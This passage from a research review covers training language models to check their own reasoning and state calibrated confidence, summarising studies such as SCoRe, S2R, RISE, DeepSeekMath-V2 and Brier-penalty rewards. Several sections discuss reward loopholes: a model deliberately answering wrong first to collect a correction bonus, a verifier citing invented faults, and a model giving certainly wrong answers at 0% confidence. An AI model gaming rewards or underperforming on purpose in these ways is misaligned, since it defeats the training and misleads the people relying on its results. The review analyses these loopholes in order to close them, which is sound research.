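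Some hesitation is therefore just a style of writing. The remarks that Lee and colleagues studied are more informative, perhaps because they are explicit judgments of particular steps, whereas *D* covers the tone of every sentence.

Like Goel and colleagues, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found more information about errors in models' activations than in their stated confidence. A probe predicted whether a chain of thought was correct with an AUROC of 0.95, while stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for right ones. The probe also worked on DeepSeek-R1, with an AUROC of 0.85. They could not use the signal to fix the errors.

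### Reviewing the chain before stating confidence

A model can also review its whole chain of reasoning before it rates its confidence in its answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a review on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and measured the calibration of those three models and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All four were released between December 2024 and February 2025. They were generally overconfident about their final answers, often rating wrong ones above 85%. They looked well calibrated on easy tests mainly because their answers there were usually correct.

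Longer reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration for Claude and o3-mini on graduate-level science questions. On short factual questions, it increased accuracy slightly but increased calibration error by more. The models also became more confident in answers that stayed wrong however long they reasoned.

Mei and colleagues had the same model review its reasoning chain and answer in a fresh session. In one example, a model guessed with 75% confidence that an art commission dated from 1961, when the right answer was 1969. On review, it flagged the chain's reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

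Asking the models neutrally to assess the chain slightly worsened average calibration, while asking them to find flaws improved it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini benefited, but Claude became more overconfident. Asking for flaws may simply lower every rating, which would help an overconfident model even if it found no real errors. Consistent with this, the version that also hid the earlier confidence rating slightly worsened calibration on StrategyQA, where the models were more often right. AUROC would help settle the question, but the study measures only calibration error.

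*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found a clearer benefit from longer reasoning. It tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs on 270 questions, adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. The model's AUROC rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens and 0.88 with the longest chains. Its average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, compared with 95% for right ones. The model therefore separated right answers from wrong ones well but was still badly overconfident, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

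A second model that read only the chain of thought gave similar confidence ratings. Podolak and Verma conclude that the rating may just summarise the alternatives that came up during reasoning, such as London and Cambridge for Charles Babbage's birthplace. If so, a review would be unlikely to flag a wrong step if the chain included no alternative to it.

Both studies scored confidence in final answers only. Mei and colleagues used one prompt that asked for a confidence rating at each step, but they didn't check those ratings against the steps. A lower rating after a review may mean that the model found the faulty step, or only that the question looked hard. Mei and colleagues call for tests of calibration at intermediate steps.

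### Unprompted checks by leading models

Nobody appears to have published a count of the mid-chain errors that the leading models of late 2026 notice. The nearest evidence is from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026), which covers command-line agents checking complete solutions. The agents almost always checked their work, although the basic instructions didn't tell them to.

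| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution correct | 12% | 49% | 49% |
| Wrong solutions caught | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Caught errors repaired | 24% | 75% | 71% |
| Solutions that passed the check and were correct | 30% | 64% | 67% |
| Final solution correct | 27% | 79% | 78% |

The stronger models caught a smaller share of their wrong solutions, probably because their remaining errors were harder to spot, but they repaired far more of those they caught. The catch rates cover only the first round of checks. Repairs of errors caught in that round account for about 19 points of GPT-5.5's 29-point improvement, so it must have later fixed some solutions that the first round missed.

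These agents could run their programs and read the error messages. In one task, a compiler rejected an agent's proof and pointed to the faulty line, which the agent then fixed. A model that rechecks a wrong step in its own chain, such as 60 − 48 = 22, gets no error message.

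## Can training teach a model to verify and correct its own steps?

Training can give a model the feedback on errors that it lacks when it rechecks its own reasoning. A program that has the correct answers can reward the model for repairing a wrong solution or for judging a solution correctly, and the model can then work on new problems without that program. Prompting alone rarely produces useful self-correction, so researchers have tried many training designs, which differ in what the model writes, what earns a reward and where the labels come from.

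### Why copying good corrections fails

The obvious method is to collect examples of successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Google DeepMind researchers tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash before building their own method, SCoRe (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*). The model answered a MATH problem, received a prompt saying that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The prompt did not indicate whether the first answer was right.

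In the table, "repaired" and "spoiled" are percentages of all 500 test problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4 | 3.6 |
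| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training on successful corrections made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, probably because every example began with an answer that needed changing. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right prevented most of these errors but halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. Adding them to the paired examples stopped the model from correcting any wrong answers.

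A second weakness of imitation is that training changes the mistakes a model makes, so a stored collection of old mistakes goes out of date. The model trained on pairs got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first answers, but worse at correcting its own new first answers.

Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model trains on answers it has just written. But a model rewarded for a correct second answer can learn either to improve a poor first answer or to write its best answer first and repeat it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two answers, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't widen, and the model soon stopped changing its first answer.

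SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't gain by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

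$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong first answer, 2 for giving two right answers, 0 for giving two wrong ones, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model could in principle earn more by getting its first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the accuracy of first answers rose to 60.0%.

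The untrained model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points when it reviewed its answers, while the SCoRe model's rose by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave its answers alone. It increased corrections more on programming problems, where Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected wrong answers on 15.2% of problems, up from 7.9%.

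The gain on MATH looks smaller when compared with ordinary training. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained only on first answers got 61.8% right in one attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score after two. Still, spending computation on corrections helped more than spending all of it on new attempts. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over 32 separate attempts added 7.4 points, while 16 attempts with one correction each added 10.5.

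*MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports the same repetition of first answers in models that write code to reproduce a chart. After one form of training, the model repeated its first program in 63% of cases. The remedy was again to train the second attempt separately before training both attempts together.

### Rewarding the final answer or every check

SCoRe always prompts the model for a second answer. In *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model instead checks each solution it writes and keeps trying until it labels one "correct".

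Training starts with imitation, using 3,100 to 4,600 example chains for each model. The wrong attempts in these chains came from the model itself. GPT-4 wrote the checks, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the answer key. The model learned to reproduce the checks and the final, correct solution, but not the wrong attempts.

Reinforcement learning follows, with one of two kinds of reward. Suppose a model solving the pens problem answers 11, notices that this would require 70 pens, answers 6 and accepts that answer. An outcome reward gives the whole chain +1 because the last answer is right. A per-action reward gives −1 for the first solution and +1 for each later solution or check. Ma and colleagues call the per-action reward "process-level", but it scores complete solutions and checks, so it doesn't show which line of a solution is wrong.

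The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0% | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| After imitation | 81.6% | 61.2% | 49.6% |
| Then rewards for each action | 83.4% | 65.4% | 53.6% |
| Then rewards for the final answer | 84.4% | 64.8% | 55.0% |

The jump from 51.0% to 81.6% is weak evidence that self-checking helps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the standard instruction-trained version scored 83.2%. Training each of the three models to imitate the same number of ordinary long chains from another reasoning model also brought it to within two points of the self-checking version. The gains from reinforcement learning are smaller, between 1.8 and 5.4 points, but easier to attribute to the method.

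Neither reward was clearly better for accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding each action improved the overall accuracy of the checks more, while rewarding the final answer more consistently raised the share of wrong answers the model caught. Both rewards made the model better at correcting wrong answers and less likely to change right answers to wrong ones.

How the model checks also matters. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its first answers by solving the problem again, it accepted 91% of right answers but caught only 57% of wrong ones. When it tested the answer another way, such as by working backwards from it, it accepted 83% and caught 68%. Ma and colleagues therefore trained on the second kind of check, although these were hard to collect. Even when told not to solve the problem again, four larger models did so in 39% to 56% of their checks.

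### Training the model to judge its own answers

A more direct approach rewards judging as a separate task. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called RISE. A model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program marks them against the answer key. The model then critiques some of these solutions and predicts the mark each one received. It earns one reward for solving the problem and another for predicting the mark correctly.

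The table compares RISE with training on solving alone, using averages over five sets of math problems. The last column shows roughly the score a judge would get by calling every solution from the RISE model wrong.

| Qwen2.5 model | Problems solved, without → with RISE | Own solutions judged correctly, without → with RISE | Calling everything wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | 75.6% |
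| 3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | 57.1% |

The smallest model did no better than a judge that rejects everything, despite its enormous apparent improvement. The models trained only on solving were too lenient. Their judgments were right only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than their solutions, which is about what a judge that accepts everything would achieve. Much of RISE's effect was therefore to make the models less lenient, but they also learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones. On MATH, the 1.5B model solved 54.6% of problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, far more than it could have by always accepting or always rejecting them.

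The better judgments modestly improved the 7B model's final answers. Weighting votes across four attempts by the model's own judgments gave accuracy 1.9 points higher than a plain vote. As with SCoRe, the model had to train on solutions it was currently producing. Its self-verification was much less accurate when it trained on judging stored solutions from another model's training run.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* goes further and removes the reward for solving problems. The model still writes solutions but is rewarded only for judging them. Half the solutions in each training batch are right and half are wrong, so a model that always gives the same verdict does no better than chance. The table shows averages over six sets of mathematics problems, except for the last three rows, which cover judgments of another model's solutions.

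| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved after rewards for solving | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solved after rewards for judging | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Solved after alternating between the two | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| Tokens per solution after rewards for solving | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
| Tokens per solution after rewards for judging | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |
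| Judged correctly before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judged correctly after rewards for solving | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judged correctly after rewards for judging | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Models trained only on judging solved problems about as well as models trained on solving, and their solutions were much shorter. But the solving results don't include the untrained models, so they don't show how much either kind of training helped. The only comparison with an untrained model covers majority votes by the 1.5B model, where training on judging added between 0 and 3.4 points on four sets. Liu and colleagues measured the 7B model at 73.8% on MATH without further training. It scored 74.7% after training with rewards for judging and 70.9% after training with rewards for solving, though the two groups of researchers sampled answers differently.

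Training a model to judge answers may help it solve problems because it often checks an answer by working the problem out again. The training also seems to help the model recover from errors in unfinished work. When GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, the model trained on judging recovered from them clearly more often than both the untrained model and the one trained on solving.

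### Grading proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof can't be graded against an answer key, because the reasoning is the answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write olympiad-style proofs and assess them without a reference solution. When they first asked a proof-writing model to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could, however, repair flaws that the verifier pointed out.

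They began by training the verifier. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall but with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score *s′*. Its reward depends on the distance from the expert's score *s*:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward has a loophole. If a proof fails because of an error in line 8, a verifier that scores it 0 still gets the full reward even if its analysis wrongly places the error in line 3. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify the score. They trained it on analyses graded by mathematicians. They then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented fault could reduce the total reward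 to zero. The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores, although the meta-verifier itself supplied those grades.

The next step was to train the proof generator to assess itself in the same way. It writes a proof, then an analysis that goes through the key or doubtful steps, and finally a score for the whole proof. The prompt says that admitting an unresolved problem is fine, and warns: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" If the output follows the required format, the reward is

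$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

*s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the generator's own score and *m* is the grade for its analysis. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case, with *m* = 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor faults) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
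| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A wrong proof gets a reward of up to 0.24 if the generator labels it wrong, and no reward if the generator labels it correct. A good proof always gets a higher reward than an accurately labeled bad one, so the generator gets the most reward by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

The self-assigned score is a verdict on the proof, not a calibrated confidence. Suppose a proof is either correct or worthless, the generator estimates a probability *p* that its proof is correct, and the analysis gets full marks whenever the score is right. A score of 1 then earns an average self-assessment reward of 0.24*p*, and a score of 0 earns 0.24(1 − *p*). Since 1 earns more whenever *p* is above 50%, the generator should give the same score at 55% confidence as at 99%. Training it to report the difference would require another kind of reward. The analysis can name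 the step that fails, but individual steps aren't scored.

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

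Self-assessment helped the finished model improve its proofs. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average score rose as the model used its own analyses to revise its proofs up to seven times. When the model chose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs were much better than average. But the final verifier graded the proofs in this test, and training had rewarded the generator for writing proofs that verifiers of this kind scored highly.

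Expert graders, who provide more independent evidence, found that the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. These results required far more computation than a single self-assessment. The model started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. On problems it failed to solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs, though Shao and colleagues give no rate for this. They also didn't test a generator trained without the 0.24 reward for self-assessment, so the contribution of that reward is unknown.

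Later work has kept the main ideas. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter verifier trained with rewards from a meta-verifier. The verifier accepts a proof only if all eight separate checks pass, and it outperformed GPT-5.5 at judging proofs.

### What training on answers alone does to self-checking

Most reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for right answers, and this training can change how well they judge their own work. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trains copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different kinds of task. Each copy then judges its own solutions, seeing either only the final answer or the whole reasoning chain. The table shows the judgment scores out of 100. The averages also include programming.

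| Training | Answers, average | Chains, average | Chains, mathematics | Chains, science | Chains, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 83.3 | 91.8 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 | 93.8 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| Using tools | 77.1 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 81.1 | 88.5 |
| Five kinds of task mixed | 73.9 | 58.1 | 86.2 | 42.6 | 27.5 |

After training on mathematics, the model became better at judging answers but worse overall at judging chains. Its judgment of chains improved slightly in mathematics but declined in other subjects. On science questions, its score for judging chains fell to 56.2. The model got 58.5% of those questions right, so accepting every chain would have worked at least as well.

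Training on a mixture of tasks did the most harm, even though the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 56% to 81%. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that, when judging whether an output follows instructions, models rely on the plan in the chain and miss mistakes in carrying it out. That can't explain the mixed model's score of 27.5. The model followed about 94% of the instructions, so it would have scored about 94 if it had relied on the plan every time. The mixed model must have rejected most of its correct outputs or failed to give usable verdicts on them.

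Training on tool use had the opposite effect, possibly because the model had to read the result of each action before choosing the next, which gave it practice at monitoring its own progress. Each copy of the model judged different solutions, so some of the changes could come from the solutions rather than from how the model judged them. The labels also mark only the final answer as right or wrong, not each step.

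Much smaller models show a related pattern. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning on multiplication mostly replaced one type of error with another. Models with 4 million and 16 million parameters rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones.

Rewarding good reasoning as well as right answers can make a model check its work more often. *PAPO* (2026) compares a model trained this way with one rewarded only for right answers, using olympiad problems that both solved. The first model included an explicit check in 48% of its solutions, and the second in 23%. Because all these solutions reached the right answer, the comparison doesn't show whether the model can catch errors.

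Labels for whole solutions can teach a model to judge individual steps, provided the model is rewarded for judging. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) show this in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their model reads someone else's solution, reasons about it, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole. The reward depends only on the verdict. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model's F1 score for finding first errors on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training.

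Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning *Z* reveals about the step labels *Y*:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

*D* is the true verdict, *R* is the information the model has before it reasons, and *P*ₑ is how often the model's verdict is wrong. All terms are in bits. Suppose both verdicts are equally likely before the model reasons, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A 10% error rate subtracts 0.47 bits. If knowing which steps are right would still leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. The bound is weaker when the steps don't determine the outcome. This fits the smaller gain on agent tasks, where the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

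### Whether a trained checker still needs an external verifier

Models trained with SCoRe, S2R or RISE can check new answers without outside help, which meets the usual definition of intrinsic self-correction. But all three methods trained the model with an answer key that marked which of its answers and judgments were right. The results show that a model can learn from an external verifier to catch some of its errors, and then keep doing so without one. They leave open whether it could have learned this without a verifier.

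This limits the method to areas where someone already has problems with reliable labels. The skill may carry over a little to other subjects. After S2R's imitation stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on four tests of logic, code, general knowledge and science by 0.2 to 3.5 points. But Ma and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the model caught on those tests.

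DeepSeekMath-V2 is harder to classify, since its last two rounds used no human labels. The verifier had earlier been trained on mathematicians' labels, and the automated process extended its training to harder proofs. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw gets a score of 1, and the generator earns the full reward for missing it too. Shao and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, which suggests that such cases were uncommon.

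Training with no outside signal has been much less successful. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was rewarded for its confidence or for agreeing with its own majority answer. Every version eventually got worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole text favoured very short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding certainty about each token led the model to repeat itself, because repeated words are easy to predict. Rewarding agreement with the majority worked for longer, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes most of the time.

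## Can training make stated confidence accurate?

The models in the previous section learned to give verdicts, not calibrated confidence. To train a model to state how likely it is to be right, researchers need a reward that depends on the probability it states.

### A reward that depends on the number

In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever confidence the model states. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while declining to answer scores 0, so the training favours guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA. On six other sets of questions, the model's calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

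They then subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the model earns

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest reward by stating the true probability. The table shows this for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

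| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

Squaring the distance is essential, because the plain distance in DeepSeekMath-V2's reward favours extreme ratings.

An accurate rating earns *p*² on average, so answers that are more likely to be correct also earn more. This depends on keeping the reward for correctness. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

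Like the Brier penalty, the log score is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability, but its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with an accurate 50% rating would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero a deliberately wrong answer rated 0% would receive.

### Results on final answers

Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the paragraphs containing the answer from each training question, so that some answers were uncertain. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness.

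| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA, right answers | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with the classifier's ratings | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

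The penalty almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other questions, the ratings were still off by 21 points on average. In a separate run on mathematics, the penalty cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for right answers lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

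*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used an algebraically identical reward on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### Confidence labels that lead to more checking

Training on confidence can also change how a model reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each GSM8K training question ten times, and used the share of right answers as the confidence label for that question. They then fine-tuned each model to write this label after its answer, without training it on any particular reasoning or answer.

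After training, 20% of Llama's GSM8K solutions contained a self-check such as "let me double-check", compared with under 1.5% before. The checks were most common where the model's confidence was lowest, and the solutions with the lowest ratings were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, its calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. Its accuracy also rose on the harder MATH problems, from 41.2% to 56.6%, though it had not trained on them.

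The model writes its rating last, so a low rating can't have prompted the checking. More likely, the training strengthened some internal signal of difficulty that affects both the reasoning and the rating. When Jang and colleagues placed the rating before the reasoning, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

Replacing accurate training labels with random ones removed about four-fifths of the increase in accuracy and length on GSM8K, but only about a third of the improvement in calibration error. Much of a drop in calibration error can therefore come from an overconfident model lowering its ratings overall, without learning which answers are doubtful.

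### Training a forecast at each point in the chain

The methods so far produce one rating for a finished answer. Han and colleagues used a method called FineCE (August 2025) to train models to rate partial answers as well. They fine-tuned each model, without a reward, to write a rollout label, which is the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer.

Sampling continuations from every partial answer quickly becomes impractical. Ten continuations at each point and four rounds of cuts would require 111,110 samples per question. Han and colleagues grouped similar partial answers and continued from only one in each group. With three groups, this would require 130 samples.

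The table compares FineCE's trained ratings on GSM8K with those from the multi-step prompt of Xiong and colleagues. Each cell gives the prompt's result first, then FineCE's.

| | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE after the first paragraph | 0.24 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.24 → 0.14 |
| ECE after the second-to-last paragraph | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.14 |
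| AUROC after the first paragraph | 0.56 → 0.74 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| AUROC after the second-to-last paragraph | 0.57 → 0.78 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.64 → 0.65 |

Calibration improved for all three models, and Han and colleagues report no loss of answer accuracy. Discrimination clearly improved only for the oldest model. Qwen's AUROC was no higher near the end of a solution, when nearly all the working was available, than after the first paragraph, so its ratings may have reflected the question's difficulty more than the quality of the working.

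### Rating the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, had models state two numbers after answering, a confidence *a* in the answer and a confidence *r* in the reasoning as a whole. Their reward, published in October 2026, subtracts a further penalty from the one that Damani and colleagues used:

$$R = z - (z-a)^2 - \begin{cases}0.4\,(a-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0.15\,r^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

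After a right answer, the penalty pulls the two ratings together. After a wrong one, it punishes high confidence in the reasoning.

With this reward, a model no longer scores highest by stating its exact probability of being right. If the only information available is that it has a 70% chance of being right, it earns the most by stating 67% for the answer and 58% for the reasoning. This slight push towards lower ratings may itself help an overconfident model.

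| Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics | Mathematics, right answers | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects, right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier penalty on the answer rating | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy lost under the plain Brier penalty and lowered calibration error further, but it hardly changed discrimination. Discrimination improved more for Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.76 under the plain penalty to 0.83.

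Lee and Lee also shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's ratings at random among its answers. On mathematics, this raised calibration error only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below the plain penalty's 0.22. Most of the improvement over the plain penalty came from the overall distribution of ratings rather than from how well they matched individual answers. In other subjects, shuffling raised the error from 0.16 to 0.19, so the match between ratings and answers accounted for most of the gain.

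### Ranking partial chains

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a model for giving its better partial chains higher confidence than its worse ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, in three stages that repeat throughout training:

1. A program cuts the chain at several points and makes the model answer immediately, four times at each point. The share of right answers is the label.
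2. A probe, here a small network that reads the model's activations at the cut, learns to predict this label.
3. The model earns 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a tenth of the confidence margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence where the label is at least one half, minus its average where the label is lower.

If the probe gives the better partial chains 85% on average and the worse ones 40%, the margin adds 0.045 to the reward. The margin alone wouldn't produce calibrated ratings, since it is highest when every better chain gets 100% and every worse one 0%. Calibration comes from the probe's own training, which uses the log score. The log score is safe here because the probe can't improve it by making the model answer wrongly.

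Before this training, the model solved 54.3% of problems across five sets of mathematics questions, and a probe on it had a calibration error of 0.101. Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy to 62.1% but also raised calibration error to 0.130. With the margin, accuracy was 61.8% and calibration error was 0.091, so the method's main benefit was keeping the gain in accuracy without making calibration worse.

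The model trained with the plain Brier penalty scored 0.189, but it stated its confidence in text, so the difference may come from the probe. Wang, Zuo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using probes throughout. Each cell gives accuracy and calibration error.

| What the extra reward depends on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty at the end | 49.6%, 0.224 | 36.6%, 0.317 | 56.4%, 0.200 |
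| Brier penalty at intermediate points | 49.3%, 0.064 | 35.0%, 0.171 | 54.9%, 0.100 |
| Margin between intermediate points | 49.2%, 0.061 | 36.0%, 0.123 | 56.0%, 0.068 |

Most of the improvement came from training at intermediate points, and switching from the Brier penalty to the margin added less. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, although the model attempted every problem 32 times.

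A simpler alternative is to train the model to write a warning instead of a number. Guo and colleagues had a model insert the word "uncertain" when its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the word and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. Under this scoring, inserting the word raises the expected score whenever the chance of a right answer is below 57%.

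After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. Accuracy on six sets of factual questions also rose from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain probably came from better formatting, since the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%. The reward didn't depend on where the marker appeared, so the result doesn't show that the marker identifies the faulty step.

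### When accuracy and calibration compete

The Brier penalty sometimes lowers accuracy, although in theory it should not, because the most probable answer also gets the highest reward on average. Lee and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It solved 59.5% of mathematics problems when training rewarded only right answers, 52.1% with the plain Brier penalty and 56.7% with RL-ARC. Wang, Zuo and colleagues tried different weights for the penalty and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, with no weight that consistently improved both.

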